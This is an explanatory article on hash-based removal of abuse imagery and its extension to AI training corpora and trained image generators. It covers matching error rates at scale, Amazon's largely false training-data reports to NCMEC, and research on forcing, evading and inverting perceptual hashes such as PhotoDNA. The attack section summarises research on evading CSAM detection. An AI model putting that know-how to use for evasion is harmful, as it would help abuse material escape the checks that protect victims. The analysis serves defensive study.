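# Hash-based takedown applied to AI training data and trained generative models

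## How hash-based removal works, and what it would mean to extend it

Hash-based takedown is a method online services use to find and remove copies of images and videos that someone has already identified as illegal or harmful. Software computes a short identifying code, called a hash, from each file and checks it against a list of hashes of banned files. This lets a company recognise a picture without keeping a copy, which matters a great deal for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) because possessing it is a crime in most places. Services use the method mainly against CSAM, but also against terrorist videos, pirated films and intimate images shared without consent.

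Image generators learn from collections of pictures, some containing billions, that their developers gather from the open web. The web includes files whose hashes are on takedown lists. The details of how hash-based removal works today determine whether it could clean these collections and whether it could be applied to models already trained on them.

### From a confirmed image to a removal

The process starts with a person looking at an image or video. In the United States, that person works for the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit that runs the CyberTipline, the national channel for reports of child sexual exploitation. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, analysts review each file at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. In Britain, assessors at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) grade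 every file by eye, and a separate team checks their grades. The assessors also record what each file shows in enough detail to sort it under the laws of five countries and an Interpol baseline, according to the IWF's *All-time hash data* page, because an image can be criminal in one country and lawful in another.

The hotline then computes the file's hash and adds it to a hash list, a shared collection that only approved organisations may use. When a user uploads a photo to a service, the service computes the photo's hash with the same algorithm and searches the list for a match. The response to a match depends on policy. The computer scientist Hany Farid, in *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (2021), lists blocking, human review and reporting among the options.

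US law requires a company that becomes aware of suspected CSAM on its servers to report it to the CyberTipline, which makes the report available to police. Using NCMEC's list to look for such files is voluntary in the US, but in Britain the regulator's codes of practice now require some services to match hashes. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025. Just over 300 companies sent reports that year, and five of them accounted for more than three quarters of the total.

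Hash-based removal works as well as it does because abuse images circulate for years. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 13.9 million were unique. Only 28% of the videos were unique. Pictures of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times in submissions over two decades. A hash lets an analyst's single decision about a picture apply to every later copy, without anyone having to look at the abuse again. Terrorist footage can spread even faster. Farid cites Facebook's figures for the day after the 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand, when the company removed 1.5 million videos of the attack, 1.2 million of them at upload. Copies were still circulating on Facebook and elsewhere two years later.

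Matches are rare on an ordinary service. The IWF's *Image Intercept*, a tool for smaller companies that cannot build their own system, compared 12,607,541 files with the IWF list in 2025 and confirmed 16,339 matches, or about one in every 770 files. The IWF cautions that the proportion varies with the kind of site.

Checking uploads doesn't remove a picture that is already on another website, so hotlines have to ask the host to delete it. NCMEC sent more than 172,000 removal notices in 2025, and the files came down after 2.6 days on average. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection automates this work with Project Arachnid, which has crawled the open web since 2017 and sends the hosting company a removal request whenever it detects a banned image. According to the *Child Sexual Abuse* page of Cybertip.ca, the Centre's tipline, the project has led to the removal of seven million images and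 videos from over 1,000 providers in nearly 100 countries. Each removal required a host that could find the file and was willing to delete it.

### Exact copies and near copies

Two kinds of hash do different jobs. One kind, the cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, changes completely if the file changes at all. In Farid's example, two one-line text files differ only in whether the first letter is a capital, but one MD5 hash begins 7b2cc72c and the other 6df033f2. If two files share such a hash, they are almost certainly the same file, so a service can act on the match with confidence. But images are constantly resized by people or compressed by messaging apps, often without anyone intending it, and each altered copy is a new file with a new hash.

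A perceptual hash stays similar when the picture stays similar. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, explains a simple one in its *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022). Software converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it and divides it into a five-by-five grid. It then gives each square a 1 or a 0, depending on whether the square is lighter or darker than the average. The 25 digits in a row are the hash. Saving the photo again at lower quality might change the digits for one or two squares close to the average and leave the rest the same.

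The usual measure of difference between two hashes of equal length is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they disagree. The system's operator chooses a match threshold, the largest distance that still counts as a match. The toy example here uses only eight squares and a threshold of 2.

| Picture | Hash | Distance from the listed hash | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The listed picture | 01101001 | 0 | Yes |
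| The same picture, saved again at lower quality | 01101011 | 1 | Yes |
| An unrelated picture | 11000011 | 4 | No |

At a threshold of 0 the system would miss the second picture, and at 4 it would make the mistake called a false positive by flagging the third, an innocent file. No setting eliminates both kinds of mistake. As Farid puts it, a service has to balance resilience against distinctiveness according to what it can tolerate.

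Eight bits are far too few for real use. There are 256 possible eight-bit hashes, and 37 of them lie within two bits of any given one, so if each bit of an unrelated picture fell like a tossed coin, about one innocent picture in seven would match. Working systems use much longer codes:

- PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009, divides an image into squares and records the strength of the edges in each. Microsoft licenses it to companies and police forces and does not publish it.
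- PDQ comes from Facebook, now Meta, which released the code for anyone to use in 2019. It describes an image as a set of waves and produces 256 bits.
- NeuralHash is Apple's, and a neural network computes it, in 96 bits. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) set out a plan to run it on customers' own devices, with a human review once an account had passed a certain number of matches.

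The PDQ hashes of two unrelated images should differ in about 128 of their 256 bits, and PDQ's developers suggest treating a distance of 30 or less as a match. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, compared about 50 million pairs of unrelated photographs and found that PDQ distances clustered tightly around 128. But photographs are not random data, and this clustering does not establish how many innocent files a service will flag when it checks billions.

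Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested how much an image can change before PDQ fails to match it, using 225,887 images from ten Australian police investigations. They altered each image in several ways and measured how far its hash moved. Converting the file to another format hardly mattered, with 99.96% of the converted copies staying within the matching threshold of 30. Adding a large opaque logo in the corner, which the researchers called an extreme test, pushed just over half of the copies outside the threshold. Cropping defeated PDQ most easily, since removing less than 5% of the picture was enough to lose the match. PDQ's designers had not built it to handle cropping. It is better at handling the routine changes that files undergo as they move between devices and services.

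A perceptual hash also does not identify what a picture shows. In Ofcom's example, two very different photos of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photos of different hamburgers may. Likewise, the hash of a listed abuse image will find copies of that image but not another photograph of the same child or the same crime. This limit is tolerable for takedown but serious when the aim is to control a model that learns from what pictures have in common.

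*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report on how to prove where a photo or video came from, concluded that fingerprinting of this type is "not a viable path to high-confidence validation". Takedown can use less certain matches because a person has already confirmed the listed file and another person can check any file that matches it.

### Who keeps the lists

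At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, and the IWF had 3,224,085 hashes on a list to which 54 of its members subscribed. These totals can't be added together to count distinct hashes, because the IWF also made its PhotoDNA hashes available through NCMEC's platform, according to its *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery*. Stella Polaris' directory entry *NCMEC Hash Sharing Platform* describes the platform as a pool of hashes from NCMEC, the IWF and the Canadian Centre.

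Other lists are made up of hashes submitted by the people pictured. StopNCII, which Meta and the British charity SWGfL developed, is for adults who fear that someone has shared, or will share, an intimate image of them. According to its *FAQ*, the person selects the image, and software on their device calculates a PDQ or PhotoDNA hash (MD5 for a video). Only the hash leaves the device. StopNCII passes it to participating platforms, which review any matching upload against their own rules. The UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) reported that people had opened more than 785,000 cases by November 2025.

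Take It Down, NCMEC's equivalent, covers nude or sexual pictures of anyone who was under 18 at the time. A US law with the same name is separate. An NCMEC handout for young people (2026) describes much the same steps, and the service received more than 130,000 submissions in 2025, covering over 273,000 images and videos. On its help page, NCMEC warns that platforms can scan only their public or unencrypted services, that a submission will not stop uploads to other sites, and that platforms may have limited means of removing content that is already posted.

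Unlike the hotlines, these two services share a picture's hash before any analyst has seen the picture. The first outsider to judge it is a moderator at a platform where a copy has appeared. This protects the victim's privacy, but it makes the list's accuracy depend on the people who submit to it. Using such a list to delete matches automatically from a collection of training images would remove the moderator's review, which is the only human check on the list.

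Outsiders also cannot easily audit the hotlines' lists. Ofcom points out that where possessing the original files is illegal, it may be impossible to establish why a given hash is on a list. It also knows of no way to convert a list from one hash function to another, so supporting a new format means hashing the original files again. The technology industry has had to do this for video, because companies had settled on incompatible systems. *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM*, from the industry group Tech Coalition, describes how NCMEC and the non-profit Thorn computed new hashes for more than 220,000 known videos so that Google's and Meta's software could use them. An AI developer that wanted to check its training data could likewise use only the formats that the hotlines offer, and only if they gave it access.

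### What a model learns from, and what it keeps

A training corpus is the collection of files, or of links to files, from which a model learns. The difference between files and links matters a great deal for hash-based removal. The best-known public example is a set of indexes from LAION, a German non-profit. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes a release that included 2.32 billion image-text pairs in English and 2.26 billion in other languages. Each entry held a web address, a caption, the picture's dimensions and a score for how well the picture and caption matched, but not the picture itself. An earlier, smaller index, *LAION-400M* (2021), came with a tool that downloads the images from such a list of addresses.

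The same photograph can therefore be on the website that hosts it and on the disks of every laboratory that ran the downloader, with its address listed in the index. Deleting the index entry doesn't remove those copies. Checking the entry is also difficult, because nobody can compute a picture's hash from its address alone. The checker must either download the picture, which is legally risky if it is the material being checked for, or match the address against a list of known bad addresses.

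Organisations have nevertheless begun to apply hash lists to training data. After researchers found links to suspected CSAM in LAION-5B, LAION worked with the IWF, the Canadian Centre and the Stanford Internet Observatory to produce a cleaned version. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), which uses the cleaned dataset, reports that 2,236 links were removed after a comparison with more than 16 million hashes of images and web addresses. Companies also check their own collections. More than 1.1 million of the CyberTipline's reports in 2025 came from Amazon AI Services and concerned potential CSAM in AI training datasets. NCMEC says those reports contained no actionable information about an offender or a victim. Reporting is less useful when the source is a scraped web page, because there is no uploader to trace.

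Computing power is not the main obstacle. Dalins and colleagues needed roughly 0.08 seconds to calculate a PDQ hash on a 2019 laptop. At that speed, one laptop would take about 14 years to hash 5.5 billion pictures, and a thousand laptops would take about five days. Searching the list also takes little computation if the hashes are stored in a suitable tree structure. According to Farid, doubling the list then adds a single comparison, which implies about 24 comparisons per picture for a list of 12 million hashes.

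The trained model is a different sort of object. Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. The training software takes a picture with its caption, adds random noise, and has the network estimate the noise. It measures the error and slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what the network produces, in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this with other pictures over many millions of rounds, and then the developer saves the weights. To make a new image, the finished model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's text, without using the training pictures.

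A model's weights are too small to hold compressed copies of all its training images. For example, a model with one billion two-byte weights, trained on two billion images, would have one byte per image, while even a small photograph takes up tens of thousands of bytes. Models do memorise some images closely enough to reproduce them, particularly images that occur many times in the training data. But even a memorised image is spread across weights that the model also uses to generate other images, so the model contains no file that a hash could match and a moderator could delete.

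A model's weights are a file, so a hosting site could use a cryptographic hash of them to recognise exact copies of a model it had banned. But anyone can download, run and further train an open-weight model, and a few minutes of extra training would produce a different file with an unrelated hash.

### The claim in five premises

The proposal to govern training data and models by hash list therefore rests on several assumptions, each of which can fail independently. Cleaning a corpus may be worth doing even if it changes nothing about the model, because it stops a developer from storing and passing on pictures of abuse. Five things would have to be true for the whole system to carry over from platforms to AI.

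1. The material is listed. Matching finds known material, which a hotline has confirmed and put on a list, and passes over novel material, which it has not. The IWF added 317,101 newly identified files in 2025. A developer who had checked a corpus against its list on the first day of that year would have missed every one of them.

2. A match is reliable. The stakes differ from those on a platform. A wrong match there can cost a person their account, whereas in a corpus it may only delete one harmless picture out of billions, so a developer could afford a looser threshold. That ceases to be true once every match also generates a report to the authorities.

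3. A matched item can be removed from every copy. A platform controls its own servers. The publisher of a dataset controls an index, and has no hold over the people who downloaded the pictures last year.

4. What a model can do depends on the listed files. With takedown the harm lies in the picture, and deleting a copy ends the harm that copy does. With a generator the harm lies in what it can produce. If it can arrive at the same output by combining things it learned from lawful pictures, a perfectly clean corpus will not prevent it.

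5. A trained model can be corrected or recalled in the same way. Deleting a photo from a server takes one command and leaves the rest of the server as it was. For a model, someone would have to change the weights so that the unwanted ability goes and the others stay, and then get that change to everyone who already has a copy.

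## Errors when billions of images are checked

A hash-matching system's false positive rate is the share of innocent files that it flags, while its precision is the share of flagged files that really are what it looks for. A system with a tiny false positive rate can still have poor precision when it checks billions of innocent files, because the false flags can outnumber the correct ones if the listed material is rare. The same software, using the same hash list, can therefore be right about almost every file it flags on a photo-sharing site but wrong about almost every file it flags in a training corpus, where listed material is much rarer.

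Suppose a collection of 5.8 billion images, about the size of LAION-5B, contains 2,236 listed items, the number of links LAION removed from its index. If the system finds all of them, its precision is 2,236 divided by the total number of flags, correct and incorrect.

| False positive rate | False flags | All flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 580 | 2,816 | 79% |
| 1 in 1 million | 5,800 | 8,036 | 28% |
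| 1 in 100,000 | 58,000 | 60,236 | under 4% |

The listed items make up about one in 2.6 million of the collection's 5.8 billion images. If the system flags more than one in 2.6 million innocent images, most of its flags are wrong. To reach 99% precision, it could flag no more than 22 innocent images in the whole collection.

False matches are a much smaller problem on an ordinary platform. The IWF's Image Intercept tool confirmed 16,339 matches among 12.6 million files in 2025. Even at the worst rate in the table, 1 in 100,000, a scan of that size would produce only about 126 false flags, and precision would be above 99%. A moderator there might never notice an error rate that would overwhelm anyone checking a web-scale corpus.

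A longer list also produces more false matches. A search tree saves the software from comparing each picture with every hash, but it finds the same matches as a full comparison would, so each hash on the list is another chance of an accidental match. If the list has 12 million image hashes and accidental matches are independent of one another, the system can flag only one innocent picture in 10 million if it wrongly matches no more than one comparison in 120 trillion. Every hash that a hotline adds makes this slightly harder to achieve.

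### PhotoDNA in ordinary use

PhotoDNA is reported to have a false positive rate below one in a trillion and to miss fewer than 2% of copies. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, attributes these figures to an NCMEC study and suspects that they mix measurement with mathematical assumptions. The number of false flags to expect also depends on whether the rate applies to each picture or to each comparison between a picture and a listed hash. At one error in a trillion, checking 5.8 billion pictures against a list of 12 million hashes would produce practically no false flags if the rate is per picture, but about 70,000 if it is per comparison.

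Steinebach, of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, measured PhotoDNA's errors himself, leaving aside deliberate attacks. As far as outsiders can tell, PhotoDNA shrinks a picture to 26 by 26 grey pixels, lays 36 overlapping squares over it and takes four edge measurements in each, which gives a hash of 144 numbers between 0 and 255. The distance between two hashes is usually calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. These distances are on a different scale from PDQ's, and Steinebach knows of no official match threshold.

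His first test used 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders, a hard set because the poses are so similar. He compressed, resized and cropped copies of each photograph and measured how much the hashes changed. He also counted collisions, meaning different images with hashes close enough to match. The table gives some of his results, converted from copies that survived to copies missed.

| Match threshold | Recompressed copies missed | Slightly cropped copies missed | Photos that matched a different photo |
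|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.4% | almost all | none |
| 150 | 1.2% | 83.6% | none |
| 200 | 0.2% | 14.5% | none |
| 225 | 0.1% | 3.9% | 0.3% |
| 300 | none | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Raising the match threshold to as high as 200 recovered more copies with no visible increase in false matches. A threshold high enough to recover nearly all the cropped copies produced some false matches, and the hash failed on more heavily cropped copies at any threshold that kept false matches low.

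For the second test, Steinebach took 160,000 everyday photographs from a public research dataset, picked 600 at random and compared each with all the others, making about 96 million comparisons. The closest pair was a correct match between colour and black-and-white versions of the same photograph. The next closest, at a distance of 221, were two shots that seemed to come from the same series, followed by photos of giraffes in one scene with their heads in different positions. PhotoDNA therefore tends to err when pictures resemble each other. Such errors could even be useful with abuse material, since an unlisted photo from the same series as a listed one may well show the same crime.

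Simple graphics may also cause errors. When Steinebach hashed nine plain test patterns, two pairs had identical hashes. The web has many logos, icons and diagrams, but he did not measure how often their hashes match those of listed photographs.

He considers a threshold between 150 and 175 a good compromise. In that range, neither test produced any collisions, and about 99% of copies still matched after many routine changes. He also warns that a service checking billions of images against a larger list might need a stricter threshold. Checking 5.8 billion images against 12 million hashes takes about 70 quadrillion comparisons, over 700 million times as many as in his second test. If PhotoDNA got one comparison in ten billion wrong, that test would very probably have found no errors, yet the full check would produce about seven million false flags. His results are good evidence that PhotoDNA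 works on a platform, but they can't show how it would perform on a training corpus.

### What Amazon found in its training data

The best evidence from a real corpus comes from Amazon, which scans images and videos from the public web before training its own models. It compares them with hashes of known CSAM, removes any matches and reports them to the CyberTipline, as US law requires for suspected CSAM. In a letter of 22 April 2026 to Chuck Grassley, chair of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) said it had removed and reported 1,098,047 items in 2025. Human reviewers had since found that 4,376 were CSAM. The other 1,093,671, or 99.60%, were false positives, and Amazon had retracted those reports.

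This is a precision of 0.4%, or one real image or video for every 250 flags, far below the worst case in the worked example. Amazon had expected many mistakes, which it accepted to avoid missing anything. In January a spokesperson told Bloomberg that "we intentionally use an over-inclusive threshold for scanning" (the investigation also ran in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, 2026).

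The loose threshold was reasonable for deletion alone, since Amazon could do without a million innocent files out of billions. But Amazon also reported everything that crossed the threshold, and false reports take up other people's time.

The scanner's error rate per image is unknown because Amazon has not published the number of images it scanned. Its transparency report for 2025 gives only "billions of pieces of publicly available content". If the total was 10 billion, the scanner wrongly flagged about one item in 9,000. For the rate to be as low as 1 in 100,000, Amazon would have had to scan about 109 billion. The letter does not name the hash function or the threshold, so nobody can compare the result with Steinebach's measurements. The 4,376 confirmed items also do not show how many listed files the scan missed.

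On Amazon Photos, its storage service, Amazon used software from the child-safety non-profit Thorn to match customers' uploads and had people verify the matches. According to Amazon, the service reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in 2025. Amazon did not use Thorn's software on its training data, so the two systems differed in software as well as in human review.

### Reports with nothing to act on

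NCMEC's first complaint was about missing information. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that Amazon gave almost no indication of where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. "There's nothing then that can be done with those reports," she said in The Star's version of the article. The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn wrote in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that NCMEC had told her the reports contained neither the file nor its hash.

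NCMEC took the same position in a March 2026 letter to the Senate, writing that "zero reports submitted by Amazon AI Services were actionable" (The Washington Times, 2026). A company representative had told NCMEC that the systems were "intentionally designed not to collect or retain information about the underlying content", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026).

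In a statement to Engadget for *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon defended itself by saying it had warned NCMEC in 2024, when it set up the reporting channel, that reports based on third-party data would not be actionable. It said it had kept the channel separate so that these reports would not dilute its others. Amazon AI Services sent 30,759 reports in 2024, about 84 a day, by Pfefferkorn's count. In 2025 it averaged about 3,000 a day.

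A warning that reports will lack detail does not alert the recipient that most of them will be wrong. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only in the last week or so of January 2026. Its analysts could not have found them without the files. Only Amazon could have caught the mistakes, and it had filed the reports before checking them.

By April, Amazon had also identified web addresses for the confirmed items, where available, and passed them to NCMEC. An address lets NCMEC ask the host to delete the picture, even if it doesn't identify an offender. For material from a public web page, the address is often the most useful information in a report.

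Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they too had found potential CSAM in training data and reported it. McNulty said in The Star that companies other than Amazon sent very small volumes of reports, but included details the police could use. But NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) later listed more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data in 2025, excluding Amazon's.

### The "Generative AI" checkbox

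For half a year the public misunderstood Amazon's reports. NCMEC added a "Generative AI" checkbox to the CyberTipline form in October 2023. According to the technical documentation, it marks a file that someone believes to be AI-generated. Pfefferkorn and her colleagues had found that companies also ticked it for other things, including text prompts that asked for CSAM and attempts to upload an existing abuse image to a chatbot. Amazon ticked it for matches with old photographs because it had found them while preparing data for AI.

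In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-generated CSAM in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The article, which also ran in The Star as *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025), attributed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports to Amazon. The newspaper issued a correction the next day, but according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, it said only that the total also included attempts to create such material and did not mention training data.

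In September, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025) gave a somewhat lower total for the same six months, 440,419, up from 6,835 a year earlier. NCMEC presented the rise as a warning to parents and communities and did not mention Amazon's share.

Bloomberg's investigation in January 2026 established that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images. Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC the same day. She pointed out that at least 78% of the reports with a ticked box in the first half of 2025 had involved no AI-generated CSAM, and that lawmakers had been citing the figures. She wanted the form to distinguish a match in training data from a newly generated image. NCMEC replied that it was already rebuilding the system to allow more detail, but that the quality of reports would still depend on the information companies chose to provide.

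Once Pfefferkorn learned about the loose threshold, she was at least as critical of Amazon, which she said should not knowingly flood NCMEC with useless or wrong reports. In two sentences, she drafted what Amazon could have explained at the start, which was that the matches came from scanning training data, the threshold was deliberately loose, and none of the material was known to be AI-generated.

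The early corrections made a new mistake by treating hash matches as confirmed CSAM. Pfefferkorn's original letter described all 380,000 reports as known CSAM, and Techdirt wrote that Amazon had been reporting images of real victims. Techdirt's article and an update to Pfefferkorn's post did note that many matches might be false. If Amazon's precision for the whole year also held for the first six months, only about 1,500 of the 380,000 reports were of actual CSAM.

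Pfefferkorn also went too far in concluding that reports of AI-generated CSAM were very low in volume. Excluding Amazon, NCMEC counted more than 182,000 reports in 2025 of offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate such material. Most concerned people using AI tools on existing abuse files, so the total is not a count of new images. But according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page, its staff also identified more than 158,000 files as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025. The companies that submitted files over that period had labelled only about 11,000 as AI-generated.

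The published totals have since changed. An earlier version of the NCMEC page listed 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025, 1.1 million of them from Amazon. The later version lists "more than 400,000" and excludes Amazon's. In over 200,000 of these, NCMEC cannot tell how AI was involved. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking NCMEC to break down its reports with a "generative AI nexus" by type of offence.

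The retracted reports are still cited in public debate. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026), an index from the research institute Childlight uses the lower figure but separately cites 1.1 million reports from Amazon and links them to content the company's model had found. The Amazon reports came from scanning data before training, and nearly all were wrong.

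### Who looks at the flags

Hash matching on platforms relies on a limited number of people to review the matches. In 2025, NCMEC labelled 14.6 million files. If Amazon had attached the files to its reports, NCMEC would have had more than a million extra to review, roughly 7% of that workload, and about 250 of every 251 would have been innocent. NCMEC avoided most of this work only because Amazon's reports contained too little information to investigate.

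Amazon was in a better position to do the checking. At ten seconds per item, reviewing 1.1 million flags would take about 3,050 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work for one person. That is a modest amount of work for a company of Amazon's size, and it eventually did the review anyway. A match in a web-scale corpus is reliable enough to justify deleting the file, but a person needs to check it before it is used to accuse someone or counted in a statistic. A developer can immediately delete every file that meets a loose matching threshold and report only the matches a reviewer confirms.

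Amazon has now adopted much of this. In August 2026, NCMEC told Grassley that Amazon had people confirm matches from the public web before reporting them, and that its reports now included the file, its name and the source address (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, 2026). Amazon also says new filters have substantially reduced false positives, but it has not published a new rate.

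Human review is harder for a small developer. At the same pace, checking the false flags from a corpus the size of LAION-5B would take about 167 hours if one image in 100,000 were wrongly flagged, and over 1,600 hours if one in 10,000 were. Someone would also have to look at the real abuse images among the flagged images. Hotlines give this work to trained analysts, but a university group or a volunteer project may have nobody equipped to do it.

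## Matches and misses that someone causes on purpose

Researchers test perceptual hashes separately against deliberate attacks, because error rates measured on ordinary photographs do not show what happens when someone alters a picture to fool the system. In a forced match, someone makes an innocent picture match a listed one. In evasion, someone changes a listed picture so that it no longer matches but still looks much the same. In inversion, someone works out from a hash what the picture shows. An ideal hash would prevent all three.

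A modern cryptographic hash comes close to preventing forced matches and inversion, but any small edit to a file is enough to avoid a match. Perceptual hashes still match after small edits, and that tolerance makes forced matches and inversion harder to prevent.

### Why tolerance helps an attacker

At PDQ's suggested threshold of 30 bits, more than 10<sup>39</sup> different hashes would match any one listed hash. These are a minute fraction of all possible hashes, so an unrelated photograph is very unlikely to match by chance. But a person trying to force a match needs to produce only one of them, whereas with a cryptographic hash they would have to produce the exact listed hash.

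A perceptual hash has to change gradually as the picture changes, so that it tolerates small edits. An attacker can therefore use a failed attempt to learn whether the picture has moved closer to a match or further from one, which isn't possible with a cryptographic hash. This helps with both forcing a match and avoiding one.

Loosening the match threshold makes evasion harder, because the picture must change more before it stops matching, but it also makes forced matches easier and adds accidental ones. Tightening it has the opposite effects. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, studied this tradeoff in client-side scanning, in which software checks pictures on the user's own device. They could alter more than 99.9% of images to avoid detection while preserving the content. They estimated that thresholds loose enough to make this harder would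 probably flag more than a billion innocent images a day.

### What researchers found

The most damaging results concern PhotoDNA, whose design Microsoft has never published. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) gave a mathematical function that produced the same hashes as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. They used it to force matches, evade detection and recover the rough shapes of pictures from their hashes. The attacks had success rates at or near 100% and took seconds or minutes on a personal laptop. The researchers concluded that PhotoDNA is "unreliable for the detection of illicit content". They had coordinated the disclosure with Microsoft, which confirmed that at least some of the attacks affect the version now in use, according to CyberInsider.

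In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, two of the same researchers, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, tested PhotoDNA and Apple's NeuralHash without using any knowledge of how they work. In theory, someone would have to hash about 280 trillion pictures to find two with the same 96-bit NeuralHash, but they found several such pairs, of visibly different images, after hashing about 65,000 pictures, all of human faces. NeuralHash also often failed to match images that should have matched. Apple dropped its plan to scan customers' photos after criticism, but NeuralHash is still on its devices, for a purpose the company has not disclosed.

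For PhotoDNA, they found pairs close enough to match after hashing between about 25,000 and 130,000 pictures, depending on the threshold. No one had previously reported collisions at thresholds this strict. Those pictures form between 300 million and 8.6 billion pairs, roughly three to ninety times as many as Steinebach compared in his larger test, which helps explain why he saw no collisions at strict settings. Finding any two pictures that collide is much easier than matching one particular listed picture, so these collisions are better evidence about accidental errors in very large collections than about what an attacker can do to a chosen target.

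Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues at Binghamton University (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*. They tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash and reported "significant robustness" to both types of attack. Attempts to push a picture's hash close to a chosen target almost never worked, except on NeuralHash at the loosest setting, where many unrelated pictures already counted as matches.

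The evasion results are less reassuring than the overall verdict. The most effective method that Madden and colleagues tried evaded PhotoDNA in most attempts, NeuralHash in a minority and PDQ almost never. The Belgian and American results on PhotoDNA therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest.

### Where the studies disagree

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what each team assumed an attacker would know. Deryck and colleagues had a working description of PhotoDNA and could study it as long as they liked. Madden and colleagues assumed that an attacker could only submit pictures a limited number of times and see the resulting hashes, and they criticised earlier studies for allowing millions of tries.

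A limit on tries is realistic only if the attacker has to ask someone else for each hash. PDQ's code is public, so anyone can run it privately. NeuralHash is on Apple's devices, and researchers can now reproduce PhotoDNA's output. The Binghamton limits therefore describe a weaker attacker than any of these systems is likely to face, although they would suit a new hash function that a company kept on its own servers.

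The teams also differed over how much an attack may damage the picture. Madden and colleagues rejected altered images that were too noisy, including some that earlier researchers would have counted as successes. This standard seems fair when the altered picture has to fool a person as well as the software. But Deryck and colleagues report evading PhotoDNA with high-quality images that look identical to the originals, so stricter rules about image quality would not exclude their attack.

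A third difference is how much of the hash must change before an evasion counts. The Binghamton researchers focused on changes of at least 30% of the hash, or 77 bits for PDQ. A service using the suggested threshold of 30 bits would therefore miss some altered copies that the study treated as caught. When the study required a smaller change, the same methods succeeded against PDQ much more often.

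### Whether a hash gives away the picture

The rough shapes that Deryck and colleagues recovered show that a PhotoDNA hash contains some data about the image, though a rough shape may not be enough to identify anyone. Services often reassure the public that a hash reveals nothing. Microsoft, for example, wrote in its transparency report to the European Union for 2024 that hashes "contain no data about the user or image".

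Madden and colleagues reconstructed recognisable images from hashes only when all the pictures were of one kind, such as faces or handwritten digits. Even then, nobody could match a reconstructed face to the real one, because the software had mostly produced a typical face. With varied photographs, it produced nothing meaningful. The paper's first version, *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms*, had reached the more worrying conclusion that images could be reconstructed from their hashes.

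The risk is greatest for people who submit hashes of their own intimate pictures, because a leaked list would contain only hashes of pictures they wanted to keep private. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) found that cheap attacks using generative AI threaten these users' privacy. It recommends secure hash matching, which uses cryptography to let two parties check whether their hashes match without revealing them to each other.

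Microsoft began testing StopNCII's list of hashes in Bing in September 2024 and has since extended it to Teams Free, OneDrive and Xbox, according to Microsoft's *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery*. Giving such lists to AI developers would help them clean their training data, but each additional holder could leak them.

### Harder hashes and human reviewers

Researchers have proposed several ways to strengthen the matching. Madden and colleagues suggest randomly changing some of the bits in each hash, so that an attacker gets less reliable feedback. In their tests, the most successful evasion attack on PhotoDNA went from working in most attempts to working in about a quarter. But the random changes also use up tolerance needed to match ordinary copies. The smallest change they report, a tenth of the bits, would move a PDQ hash by about 26 bits, leaving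 only about 4 bits of the suggested 30-bit tolerance for recompression and resizing.

*Double Down on Defense* (2026) proposes DualShield, which strengthens perceptual hashes computed by a neural network without retraining the network. When comparing two pictures, DualShield adds random noise to both several times and combines the results, so that one carefully chosen change has less effect. It also makes an invisible change to a picture before it is published, so that later copies are easier to recognise. Across eight hash functions and three sets of images, the combination made attacks much less successful and kept accidental matches low.

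DualShield also has a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain, very small size can defeat the match. If the paper measures brightness on the usual scale from 0 to 1, a change at that limit, spread evenly across even a small picture, would alter each pixel by less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. For larger changes, the evidence comes from the attacks the researchers tried.

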